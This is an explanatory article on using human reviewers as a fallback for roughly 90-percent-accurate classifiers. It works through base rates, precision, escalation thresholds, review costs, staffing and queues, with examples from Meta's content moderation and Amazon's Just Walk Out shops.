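# Human Review as a Fallback for Classifiers That Are About 90 Percent Accurate

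## How human fallback works and what 90 percent accuracy means

In human fallback, an automated classifier decides most cases and people decide the rest. A classifier is a program that sorts each case into a category, such as "violation" or "no violation". Human fallback usually replaces an older system in which an organisation paid people to check everything, or at least everything that somebody had complained about. Post offices use it to read addresses, banks to look for money laundering, hospitals to screen X-ray images and social networks to find posts that break their rules.

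Computer scientists study human fallback as classification with a reject option, or selective prediction. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow, who worked out the best tradeoff between errors and rejected cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) dates that work to 1957. In the modern form, a second function estimates how far to trust each of the classifier's answers, and the system answers only when that estimate reaches a threshold. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the estimate is any good, raises accuracy on the cases the system still answers.

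An organisation that knows only that its classifier is right nine times in ten cannot work out how many reviewers it can do without, or how many real violations will get past the system. It also needs to know how common violations are, which cases people see, and how often those people are wrong.

### From the arrival of a case to a decision

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it uses a model to predict whether a post is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence. Based on the prediction, separate software then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people, or sends it to a review team (Meta, 2022). Because prediction and action are separate, the company can change what happens at a given score without building a new model.

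Thresholds determine what the system does with each score. Suppose the score estimates the probability of a violation, from 0 to 1, and the two thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. The system clears every case below 0.05, acts on every case above 0.95 and escalates the rest to a person. Research papers often express this rule with a single threshold. In *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the system rejects a case if the highest probability the model gives to any category is below a threshold t. With two categories and t at 0.95, this gives the same two cut-offs.

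A score near the middle identifies ambiguous cases, where the model finds two categories about equally likely, but it identifies novel cases less reliably. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and machines, distinguishes ambiguous cases, which lie close to the boundary between categories, from novel cases, which differ from anything in the training data. Ordinary training gives a model no way to detect that a case is unfamiliar, so it can be confident and wrong about one. Some designers therefore look for other signals. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) has several AI agents judge the same post and compares their conclusions and justifications. It proposes escalating based on how the agents disagree as well as how much. The paper leaves to future work a trial with human reviewers, which would measure whether this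 improves decisions or saves time.

Cases sent for human review join a queue, and their order matters when there are more cases than reviewers can read. Meta (2024) ranks cases by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. A reviewer then decides each case, and the company uses each decision to train the classifier.

Retraining on reviewers' decisions has a weakness because the new examples come mostly from cases that the system sent to reviewers. Cases that the classifier cleared with confidence get no human label, so ordinary review does little to correct the classifier's errors on those cases. Reviewers' mistakes also enter the training data.

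### Three designs

Organisations place people at different points in this sequence, and "a human reviews it" can refer to any of them.

In the most cautious design, the classifier can clear cases on its own, but a person reviews every case it flags before any action is taken against anyone. Punzi and colleagues call the general form of this design human oversight, in which the reviewer sees both the case and the classifier's prediction, then accepts or rejects the prediction. The workload equals the number of flags, so a classifier with many false alarms needs a large team. Reviewers may also agree too readily with the classifier's predictions, a tendency known as automation bias.

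Another design sends people only the uncertain cases. The classifier clears cases at one end of its scoring scale and acts on cases at the other. Jeff King and Kate Gotimer, two directors at Facebook, wrote in *How We Review Content* (2020) that the company's software might remove a post when it rated a violation as nearly certain and would otherwise rank the post for a reviewer. The organisation chooses the reviewers' workload by setting the thresholds, but mistakes at either end of the scale take effect without human review.

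Another option is to let the classifier decide every case and have a person review a decision only if someone appeals. Meta does this for some severe penalties. Under the policy in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), staff make the final decision when a user appeals after their account is disabled. This design can need very few reviewers, but it depends on affected people knowing about the decision, understanding how to contest it and thinking an appeal is worth the trouble. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were right.

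Real systems mix the three. King and Gotimer's plan was to remove posts automatically when the likelihood of a violation was very high, have people review the most important remaining posts, and give reviewers more time to handle appeals and measure the quality of the automation.

### Accuracy and the base rate

Five quantities describe how well a classifier performs, and all of them are calculated from the counts of four outcomes. The classifier can flag a real positive, miss a real positive, flag a negative (a false alarm) or leave a negative unflagged.

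- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier sorts correctly.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that really are what the organisation wants to find.
- Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of real positives that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of real negatives that it leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real positives.

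The table applies a classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity to 1,000,000 cases a day, at two base rates.

| | 1 percent base rate | 50 percent base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Real positives flagged | 9,000 | 450,000 |
| Missed cases | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| False alarms | 99,000 | 50,000 |
| Negatives left alone | 891,000 | 450,000 |
| All flagged cases | 108,000 | 500,000 |
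| Precision | 8.3 percent | 90 percent |
| Accuracy | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Accuracy of a program that never flags anything | 99 percent | 50 percent |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. At the 1 percent base rate, though, eleven of every twelve flags are false. There are 99 times as many negatives as positives, so a 10 percent error rate among the negatives produces far more flags than a 90 percent success rate among the positives. The general formula is

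precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Teachers often warn about the case in the bottom row. In Google's machine-learning course, the example is a class that appears 1 percent of the time, where a model that always answers "negative" is 99 percent accurate and useless. In a more extreme example from a 2025 lecture at Pomona College, about 30 of a million emails are phishing, so a program that never reports phishing is 99.997 percent accurate.

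Accuracy behaves in this way because it is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with the base rate as the weight:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate).

At a 1 percent base rate, sensitivity can contribute at most one percentage point to accuracy. In a million cases, a classifier that flagged 90,000 innocent cases and none of the 10,000 real positives would still be 90 percent accurate. So 90 percent accuracy alone does not mean that the system catches 90 percent of the real positives.

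A base rate of 1 percent is not unusually low. Meta removed less than 1 percent of the content on Facebook and Instagram for breaking its rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The numbers are smaller for single categories. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence is an estimate of what users can still encounter after enforcement, so it indicates only the order of magnitude of the base rate among incoming posts. At a base rate of 0.2 percent, the classifier in the table would have a precision of under 2 percent.

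Companies also publish figures near 90 percent that measure something other than accuracy. Meta's enforcement precision, for example, averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision at that level is a much harder standard than 90 percent accuracy. To reach 90 percent precision in the left-hand column of the table while catching 9,000 real positives, a classifier could raise only 1,000 false alarms. That requires a specificity of about 99.9 percent and gives an accuracy of 99.8 percent.

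How serious an error rate seems also depends on the denominator. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta describes the same mistakes as about one in ten removals and as fewer than one in a thousand pieces of content. Both figures can be true, but the first is more relevant to someone whose post was removed.

Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that, for most types of violation, the company's technology finds more than 90 percent of the content it acts on before any user reports it. *Automated Content Moderation*, a primer by Chowdhury, a former Facebook risk specialist, cites a similar figure of 97 percent for hate speech. Neither figure measures sensitivity, because both count only content that the company acted on and leave out violations that everybody missed.

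### "90 percent correct" and "90 percent need no person"

A classifier that gets 90 percent of decisions right cannot necessarily handle 90 percent of the work, because the share of cases that people must review also depends on the base rate. In the table, if people review everything flagged at the 1 percent base rate, they see 108,000 cases, and 89.2 percent of cases need no human review. That share is close to the classifier's accuracy only by coincidence, but the similarity helps explain why people sometimes confuse the two. At the 50 percent base rate, the accuracy is the same, but people must review half of all cases.

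*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a paper on software for medical notes, defines escalation rate and selective accuracy separately. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides alone, and the escalation rate, which the paper calls the deferral rate, is 1 minus coverage. Selective accuracy is the share of automatic decisions that are correct. An organisation that wants to replace reviewers needs to know both measures, and it cannot work out either from the classifier's overall accuracy.

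Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the organisation sends the 100 least confident cases to people and automates the other 900. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the escalated cases contain about 10 of the 100 errors. The other 90 or so go through, and the automatic decisions are still only about 90 percent correct. If the confidence scores are good enough to put 60 errors among the escalated cases, 40 go through and the automatic decisions are 95.6 percent correct. The automatic decisions would be error-free only if all 100 errors were among the 100 escalated cases, which is unrealistic.

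Human fallback depends on ranking, which is whether wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. The Pap smear paper separates this from calibration, which is whether answers given 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. It also criticizes work in its field for typically reporting accuracy but rarely how many cases the system would refer to a person.

In a content moderation experiment, *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The models had to decide whether each video fell into categories such as drugs or violent injury, and they were right roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a second, simpler model to predict when a language model's answer was wrong. It used the probabilities behind the answer, the language model's stated confidence, and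 whether the language model had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. The system escalated an answer when its predicted chance of being correct fell below a threshold.

The researchers fixed the number of errors at 45 in a test set of about 300 videos, so every language model was about 85 percent accurate by construction. The escalation rate still ranged from 5 percent for one model to 27 percent for another, and from 2 to 54 percent when the only signal was the probability of the model's preferred answer. This is good evidence that accuracy alone does not determine how much work goes to human reviewers. The rates themselves are not ones to expect in the field, because the test sets had an artificial share of errors and the thresholds reflected one assumption about costs.

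A low escalation rate was not always a good sign either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, the system escalated only 15 videos. Since the test set held 45 errors, at least 30 of them must have passed without human review.

### False alarms and missed cases

Reviewing only flagged cases can correct false alarms but not missed cases. Suppose people review all 108,000 flagged cases in the left-hand column of the table and make no mistakes. They dismiss the 99,000 false alarms and confirm the 9,000 real positives. Precision rises from 8.3 to 100 percent and accuracy from 90 to 99.9 percent. Sensitivity stays at 90 percent because the 1,000 missed cases are among the 892,000 that the classifier cleared, which no one reviews.

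Giving reviewers more training or more time per case does not help them catch the violations a classifier misses, because those cases never reach them. Escalating uncertain cases recovers some misses with scores close to the threshold, but not those the classifier confidently scored as harmless. Appeals on a social network recover almost none, because they usually come from people whose posts the company removed, and the author of a violating post that stays up has no reason to complain.

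A missed case therefore has to reach a person by a route that does not depend on the classifier's decision, such as a user report. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers as stepping in where the technology misses something as well as where it needs more input. User reports work less well when the people who could complain do not know that anything is wrong, as with a tumour on a scan or a laundered payment. An organisation can also have people check a random sample of the cleared cases, as lawyers do to estimate how many relevant documents a search has missed.

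The organisation can also lower the threshold for flagging, which catches some cases it would otherwise miss but adds false alarms. Chowdhury regards the trade-off between removing innocent posts and leaving prohibited ones up as unavoidable for a platform that uses these tools. Human fallback eases this trade-off because reviewers can correct some of the extra false alarms, but only as many as they have time to read.

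Precision alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company has people relabel a sample of the content it has acted on, which cannot include missed cases. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that the company estimates prevalence separately, by sampling and labelling content.

### The error rate of the people being replaced

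A thousand missed cases a day sounds like an argument against automation. It is one only if people would have missed fewer.

The best-known figure for human error in content moderation comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. In a November 2018 note, included in the Dutch Ministry of Health's published emails (2020), he wrote that review teams made the wrong call in more than one of every ten cases, depending on the type of content. He attributed most mistakes to the difficulty of applying detailed rules, such as telling a racial slur from a condemnation of one. A New York University report later applied a 10 percent error rate to 3 million flagged items a day and estimated about 300,000 mistakes a day, as VentureBeat reported. This estimate is rough because it uses one error rate for every kind of content.

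Zuckerberg's figure is not directly comparable with a classifier's 90 percent accuracy, because reviewers mostly saw posts that somebody had reported or software had flagged, which are harder to judge than posts drawn at random. A fair test gives the same cases to both and counts missed cases and false alarms separately. Meta describes a test of this kind, in which it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than existing methods. The company runs the test itself, and the correct answers come from people, who also make mistakes. To estimate precision, Meta may have two people label a sample and a third settle any disagreement.

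The comparison should also include the cases the old team never opened. Zuckerberg wrote in his note that for most of Facebook's history reviewers waited for reports, so they could not remove harmful posts that nobody reported. If users had reported half of all violations and reviewers had recognised 90 percent of those, the old arrangement would have caught 45 percent of violations. A classifier that scanned every post and was no better than a reviewer at recognising a violation would have caught 90 percent.

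When people do check everything, the result can be the opposite. The next table shows results at the earlier 1 percent base rate if reviewers, like the classifier, have 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and their mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

| | People check every case | Classifier alone | People check what the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a person sees | 1,000,000 | 0 | 108,000 |
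| Real positives caught | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Missed cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| False alarms that stand | 99,000 | 99,000 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 8.3 percent | 8.3 percent | 45 percent |

With fallback, reviewers read about a ninth of the cases and remove nine-tenths of the false alarms. Missed cases nearly double, because both the classifier and the reviewer now have to identify a real positive. Fallback should therefore suit an organisation whose main worry is wrongful accusation, but it may not suit one that is looking for tumours.

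The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's. If reviewers made mistakes on exactly the cases the classifier got wrong, they would confirm every false alarm and the review would achieve nothing. Punzi and colleagues cite evidence that people and models make different errors, which is the main reason to expect combining them to help.

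Classifier errors also cluster more than human errors, because reviewers make mistakes separately while a fault in one classifier affects every case it touches. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore place quite different demands on the review team, which would need spare capacity to handle a sudden rise in appeals during a bug like that.

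## When a smaller review team costs less

An organisation saves money with human fallback if the reviews it no longer pays for would have cost more than running the classifier and covering any extra errors. The organisation pays for reviews itself, but errors often harm someone else, such as a patient or a person who loses an account, so an organisation that counts only its own spending will tend to automate too much.

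### The cost of each system

The average cost of a case under human fallback is

cost per case = machine cost + (escalation rate × review cost) + (remaining error rate × cost of an error).

The remaining error rate covers every wrong final decision, whether the classifier made it alone or a reviewer made it on an escalated case. With full human review there is no machine cost and the escalation rate is 1, so a case costs one review plus the reviewers' error rate times the cost of an error. Fallback is cheaper when

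(1 − escalation rate) × review cost > machine cost + (extra errors per case × cost of an error).

Suppose the classifier costs 1 cent a case to run, a review costs 1 dollar, and an error of either kind costs 20 dollars. The table applies these prices to the three systems compared earlier, at 1,000,000 cases a day and a 1 percent base rate.

| Daily cost in dollars | People check every case | Classifier alone | People check what the classifier flags |
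|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviews | 1,000,000 | 0 | 108,000 |
| Remaining errors | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 236,000 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | 2,010,000 | 354,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases costs about an eighth as much as reviewing everything. A third of the saving comes from the smaller team and the rest from fewer errors, because a false alarm stands only if the classifier and a reviewer make the same mistake.

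The result depends on treating a missed case as no worse than a false alarm. Fallback misses 900 more cases a day than full review. If a false alarm still costs 20 dollars, full review is cheaper once a missed case costs more than 2,960 dollars. If false alarms cost nothing, that threshold drops to 980 dollars. A missed tumour probably costs far more than either figure, and a missed piece of spam probably costs far less.

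The formula also doesn't show that much of the machine cost is fixed. If an organisation spends 5 million dollars building the classifier and then saves 88 cents a case on reviews, it recovers the money in six days at 1,000,000 cases a day, but needs more than 15 years at 1,000 cases a day.

### Chow's rule

The formula compares whole systems. An organisation can use Chow's rule to decide whether to escalate a particular case. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1970 paper by Chow among the work on classifiers that can decline to classify a case at a constant cost.

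Let x be the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong, c the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. Letting the answer stand costs x × c on average. Sending the case to a reviewer who never makes mistakes costs r. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

x > r ÷ c.

If an error costs 20 dollars and a review costs 1 dollar, the organisation should escalate every case with more than a 5 percent chance of error. Real reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong with probability h, escalating a case costs r + (h × c) on average, and the condition becomes

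x > (r ÷ c) + h.

With reviewers who err 3 percent of the time, the cut-off rises from 5 to 8 percent.

With two categories, this rule produces two thresholds. If p is the probability that a case is a violation, the chance of error is p when the classifier clears the case and 1 − p when it acts. A 5 percent cut-off therefore gives the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 used earlier, and an 8 percent cut-off gives 0.08 and 0.92.

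The thresholds need not be symmetrical. Suppose a missed case costs 200 dollars, a false alarm costs 20 dollars, a review costs 1 dollar and reviewers are perfect. Clearing a case without review then costs 200 × p dollars on average, so review is cheaper whenever p exceeds 0.005. The lower threshold therefore moves from 0.05 to 0.005, while the upper threshold stays at 0.95. When violations are rare, most cases have low scores, so this change could add a great deal of review work.

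The value of h should be the reviewers' error rate on the cases they would receive, which is usually higher than their average. If they misjudge 20 percent of ambiguous posts, the cut-off for those posts is 25 percent, so a post that the classifier has a 24 percent chance of getting wrong is not worth escalating. An organisation that measures h on ordinary cases will escalate too many hard ones.

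The rule also requires accurate estimates of the classifier's chance of error. If a classifier reports a 3 percent chance of error on cases it gets wrong 10 percent of the time, the rule will leave those cases to the classifier, although at these prices a person should review them.

### Why the confidence score matters more than accuracy

In the earlier example, the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. Suppose the organisation escalates the least confident fifth of cases instead of the least confident tenth. If those 200 cases contain 60 of the 100 errors, 40 remain among the other 800, an error rate of 5 percent. If errors are unrelated to confidence, 80 remain and the error rate is still 10 percent.

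The next table uses the same prices as before and reviewers who err 3 percent of the time.

| Per 1,000 cases | People check every case | Fallback, 60 percent of errors escalated | Fallback, 20 percent of errors escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Remaining errors | 30 | 46 | 86 |
| Total cost in dollars | 1,600 | 1,130 | 1,930 |

Both fallback systems have the same accuracy before review and the same escalation rate, but one costs less than full human review and the other costs more. With an uninformative score, every case has a 10 percent chance of error. That is above the 8 percent cut-off, so Chow's rule would escalate every case and the classifier would save nothing.

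Before it changes its staffing, an organisation can check how the classifier's errors vary with its confidence. It sorts a set of test cases with trustworthy answers by confidence and counts the errors in each fifth. Improving the confidence score can reduce errors among automatic decisions more than improving accuracy does. In this example, a classifier that was 92 percent accurate but had an uninformative score would get 8 percent of its automatic decisions wrong, compared with 5 percent for the less accurate classifier with the better score.

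### Two thresholds and diminishing returns

Many organisations have a fixed review budget and no agreed price for an error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) takes the budget as given and looks for the pair of thresholds that performs best within that budget. Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are perfect and that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated.

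Under these assumptions, reviewing a case with score p prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average. At a score of 0.5, one review in two prevents an error. At 0.05 or 0.95 it takes 20 reviews to prevent one, and at 0.01 it takes 100. To make as few errors as possible on a limited budget, the organisation should therefore start with cases scored at 0.5 and work outwards until the budget runs out. Chow's rule adds a stopping point. If an error costs 20 dollars and a review costs 1 dollar, the organisation should stop at 0.05 and 0.95, even if it has reviewers to spare.

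Muric and Minton tested the approach in a simulation with 10,000 cases. They drew the scores from distributions with one peak near 0 and another near 1, tried 900 pairs of thresholds and repeated each trial 100 times. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

When the two peaks were equal, the best possible F1 with a fifth of cases reviewed was about 0.93. The classifier in that simulation would be right about 88 percent of the time on its own, so it is a fair model of a 90 percent accurate system. Its scores were only moderately informative, since the least confident fifth of cases held about 40 percent of the errors. Reviewing that fifth removes 4.7 errors per 100 cases, and reviewing the next fifth removes about 3 more at the same cost.

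Precision rose quickly with a small amount of review and then levelled off, while sensitivity rose more slowly. An organisation worried about missed cases will therefore probably need more reviewers than one worried about false alarms. The range of scores worth reviewing is centred on 0.5 if the aim is to minimise errors, but it can be lopsided if the aim is a high F1 score, because the cut-off that maximises F1 is usually below 0.5.

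The researchers also applied the method to their own company's system for entity resolution, which decides whether two records refer to the same person or thing. The expected F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3 percent of pairs going to reviewers, and close to 0.99 with fewer than 5 percent. These figures are much weaker evidence than they seem, because Muric and Minton had no correct answers for these pairs and calculated F1 from the classifier's own probabilities. An overconfident classifier would therefore get an excellent expected F1. The example does show that review can be cheap when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, provided the scores are reliable.

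### Learning to defer

Both methods described so far treat reviewers as interchangeable. But one reviewer may know the slang in a post and another may not, and some cases that are hard for the classifier are just as hard for every reviewer. In learning to defer, a system estimates whether the classifier or a given reviewer is more likely to be right about each case.

Mozannar and colleagues describe a version with one person. They train a classifier together with a second model, the rejector, which assigns each case to the classifier or the person. The training minimises the error rate of the pair:

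system error rate = share of all cases assigned to the classifier that it gets wrong + share of all cases assigned to the person that he or she gets wrong.

An organisation can cap the share of cases that go to the reviewer, for example at 10 percent. The classifier does not have to be good at the cases the reviewer will take, so it can specialise in the others. The reviewer may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as a patient's history alongside a chest X-ray.

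Training such a pair is difficult. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, if a conjecture most computer scientists believe is true, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when a perfect pair of simple linear models exists. They offer an exact method for problems of moderate size and a faster approximation for larger ones. Training data are also expensive, because each case needs both the person's answer and the correct one.

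Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, raise a more practical objection in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. A classifier that has specialised in its own share of the work will do worst on the cases meant for people, but it has to decide those cases if reviewers are off sick. They therefore train the classifier on all cases and train the model of the reviewers separately.

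The method estimates the chance that the classifier is right about a case and the chance that each analyst is right about it. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to maximize the number of correct decisions without giving any analyst more work than he or she can do. Without that limit, the calculated best policy would often be to send every case to the most accurate analyst. The method can learn from ordinary work records because it needs only one analyst's decision on each past case.

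The researchers tested the method on bank account applications, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, which were split between the classifier and a team of nine analysts. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. Both the applications and the analysts were synthetic. The researchers generated each analyst's mistakes from a formula, so the analysts never got tired or changed their habits. In one typical setting, the analysts caught about 83 percent of the fraud among the alerts and wrongly rejected about 28 percent of the legitimate applications.

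The experiment provides little evidence about how small a team can be. Alves and colleagues gave each analyst and the classifier roughly a tenth of the alerts, so people decided about 90 percent of them by design. The 8.4 percent saving came from assigning alerts better within a team of a given size. That would be worthwhile for a large bank, but it is small compared with the difference between reviewing all cases and reviewing a ninth of them.

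### How many reviewers the work needs

If a reviewer can decide 300 cases in a shift, reading all 1,000,000 daily cases takes about 3,333 reviewers each day, while reading only the 108,000 flagged cases takes 360. If the queue runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the organisation has to employ at least 504 people to have 360 at work each day, before allowing for holidays and illness.

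The comparison assumes that a flagged case takes no longer to review than an average one. It probably takes longer, because the classifier has removed most of the cases that a person could dismiss at a glance. If flagged cases take twice as long, the team needs 720 reviewers on each shift instead of 360, which is still a large saving.

Reviewers' own misses add to the classifier's. If the classifier flags 90 percent of real positives and reviewers recognise 85 percent of those, the two stages together catch 76.5 percent (0.90 × 0.85). Out of 10,000 real positives, the classifier misses 1,000 and the reviewers dismiss another 1,350, leaving 7,650 caught. Reviewers who read everything would have caught 8,500 at the same 85 percent rate.

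The 76.5 percent figure assumes that the classifier and the reviewers make errors independently. If the reviewers would also miss every case the classifier missed, the flagged cases would be the easier ones, and the two stages would catch 85 percent. If the classifier and the reviewers never missed the same case, the two stages would catch 75 percent. Overlapping errors therefore reduce the loss from missed cases but make review less useful against false alarms.

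### What happens when the team falls behind

A team of 400 can make 120,000 decisions a day, so 108,000 flags use 90 percent of its capacity. Suppose the false alarm rate rises from 10 to 12 percent because of drift, a change in the incoming cases that makes the classifier less accurate than it was in testing. False alarms rise from 99,000 to 118,800 a day, and total flags rise to 127,800. The classifier's accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points, to 88 percent, but the team has 18 percent more work and can no longer keep up.

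The backlog grows by 7,800 cases a day. After 30 days it holds 234,000 cases, and a new case waits about two days if reviewers work in order of arrival. Once fixing the classifier brings flags back down to 108,000 a day, the team can review only 12,000 extra cases a day, so it needs almost three weeks to clear the backlog.

Queues also form before a team reaches its limit, because cases do not arrive at a steady pace. In the standard model of a single reviewer with random arrivals, the average wait before a review begins is

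average review time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy).

At 300 cases in an eight-hour shift, a review takes 1.6 minutes. A case waits about 14 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time, 30 minutes at 95 percent and more than two and a half hours at 99 percent. A large team with one shared queue has much shorter waits, since random variations in a flow of 108,000 cases a day mostly cancel out. The formula is more relevant to small specialist groups, such as the only two people on a shift who can read a particular language. For large teams, surges with a common cause, such as a software fault or a news event, are a bigger risk than random variation.

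Average capacity over a long period can therefore be misleading. Alves and colleagues set limits for each batch of cases because, they point out, balancing work over a month is different from balancing it every day.

A manager with too many cases can let them wait, tell reviewers to work faster or raise the threshold for flagging. Some decisions can safely wait, but delay is serious when a payment is in progress or someone has threatened violence. Faster reviews usually mean more mistakes. Raising the threshold shrinks the backlog, but some of the cases it removes are violations that will then go unreviewed. The size of the team then determines how many violations the system catches, as can happen when banks set alert limits to match their number of investigators.

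### Costs that business cases leave out

A proposal to automate review often includes the salaries saved and the price of the software, but several other costs start only after the old team has gone.

Audits of cleared cases are one of them. In the running example, only about one cleared case in 900 is a real positive, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 11 and take 33 reviewer shifts to read. With so few positives in the sample, the daily total among cleared cases could reasonably be anywhere between about 500 and 1,750. Estimating it to within about 20 percent would take a sample of roughly 86,000, nearly as many as the team reviews in a day.

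Organisations may be able to reduce the cost of an audit by using an AI system for part of it. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing whether an AI judge, a person or both in turn should review each item in a sample. The review stops when there is enough evidence to say whether the overall rate of violations is acceptable. In numerical experiments, the procedure cost up to 36 percent less than the cheaper of an all-human and an all-AI test when the researchers varied the cost of human review, and up to 39 percent less when they raised the required level of certainty. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. Because the procedure tests only the overall rate of violations, it can replace some audit work but cannot decide individual cases. It also assumes that the human reviewers are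 always right.

Appeals take longer than first reviews because somebody has to read the complaint as well as the case. With the number of reviewers in the first table, 9,900 false alarms go uncorrected each day. If one in five of the people affected appeals, and an appeal takes as long as five reviews, the organisation needs another 33 reviewers. Some people who were penalised correctly will also appeal, which adds to the work.

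Retraining needs new labelled examples whenever the cases change, and these should not all come from the reviewers' everyday decisions. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies systems in which the people who take the escalated cases also supply the training labels. In its model, each reviewer is always right about one group of people and no better than chance about another. If 80 percent of reviewers are biased against the same group, decisions start out 60 percent accurate for that group and 90 percent accurate for the other. The paper proves that repeated training on these labels does not narrow the gap. It suggests using what the organisation knows about its reviewers to match them with suitable cases from the start. An organisation could also pay for independent labels, which would add to the cost of each retraining.

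Spare staff are the easiest cost to cut, although they are among the hardest people to replace quickly. On a normal day, no backlog justifies keeping the 40 extra people in the team of 400, but without them the team would be busy all the time and any rise in flags would start a queue. If the classifier fails after a company has dismissed most of its experienced reviewers, the company may need months to hire and train new ones. An annual budget based on an average day does not include that risk.

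### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out system shows how much a business can depend on its escalation rate, and how hard it can be for outsiders to find out the rate. The system uses cameras, weight sensors and AI to work out what each shopper takes from the shelves. Shoppers leave without going to a till and get a receipt afterwards. Amazon used the system in its Amazon Go convenience shops, launched in 2018, and later in larger Amazon Fresh supermarkets.

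In mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling footage to train Just Walk Out, its cashier-free checkout system, and double-checking some transactions. This figure comes from reporter Theo Wayt's later summary, in The Information, of the site's May 2023 article *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*. The system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which draws on the same reporting.

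The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove Just Walk Out from its American grocery shops. Headlines then described the system as a crowd of remote workers watching people shop. Amazon called such reports "erroneous" in a post quoted by Retail Technology Innovation Hub in *Amazon hits back at media reports*. The company had already disputed the number of workers but acknowledged that they labelled footage and validated some transactions.

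Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, asked Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, about the 700 figure, and Kumar said it sounded high. He agreed that staff had labelled a significant portion of early sessions in the large shops, but said they did so to train the algorithms, not while customers waited for receipts. He said people reviewed only a small share of receipts, but would not say how small.

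The two accounts may partly describe different work. Labelling old footage is a development cost that should fall as the system improves, while checking doubtful receipts is a running cost that grows with every sale. If most of the 700 reviews were labels, we can infer little from them about the escalation rate. If most were checks, Amazon was paying for cameras and sensors and also for people to look at a large share of its sales. That share could be lower than the number of reviews per 1,000 sales suggests, because one large basket might need several reviews. Without a breakdown from Amazon, nobody outside the company can tell how many reviews were of each kind. The reported target still suggests that Amazon's business plan required people to be involved in no more than about one sale in 20.

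The process Kumar describes matches the designs that researchers recommend. Staff checked events when the system's confidence fell below a threshold. They also studied some events near the threshold to learn what would have made the system more certain, and sampled videos to measure accuracy because, in Kumar's words, the system "can't audit itself". These checks are sensible, and each requires staff.

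Amazon gave reasons other than human review for abandoning Just Walk Out in supermarkets. Kumar told Del Rey that people on big grocery trips wanted to see a running total and know whether their coupons had worked. Amazon replaced the system there with Dash Carts, trolleys that scan items and show the bill. Kumar also said the carts would always be cheaper, because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, while the cost of Just Walk Out depends on the floor area it covers. An Amazon spokesman said that planned changes to the shops' layouts and products would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. A supermarket that often moves its shelves would need to repeat that retraining.

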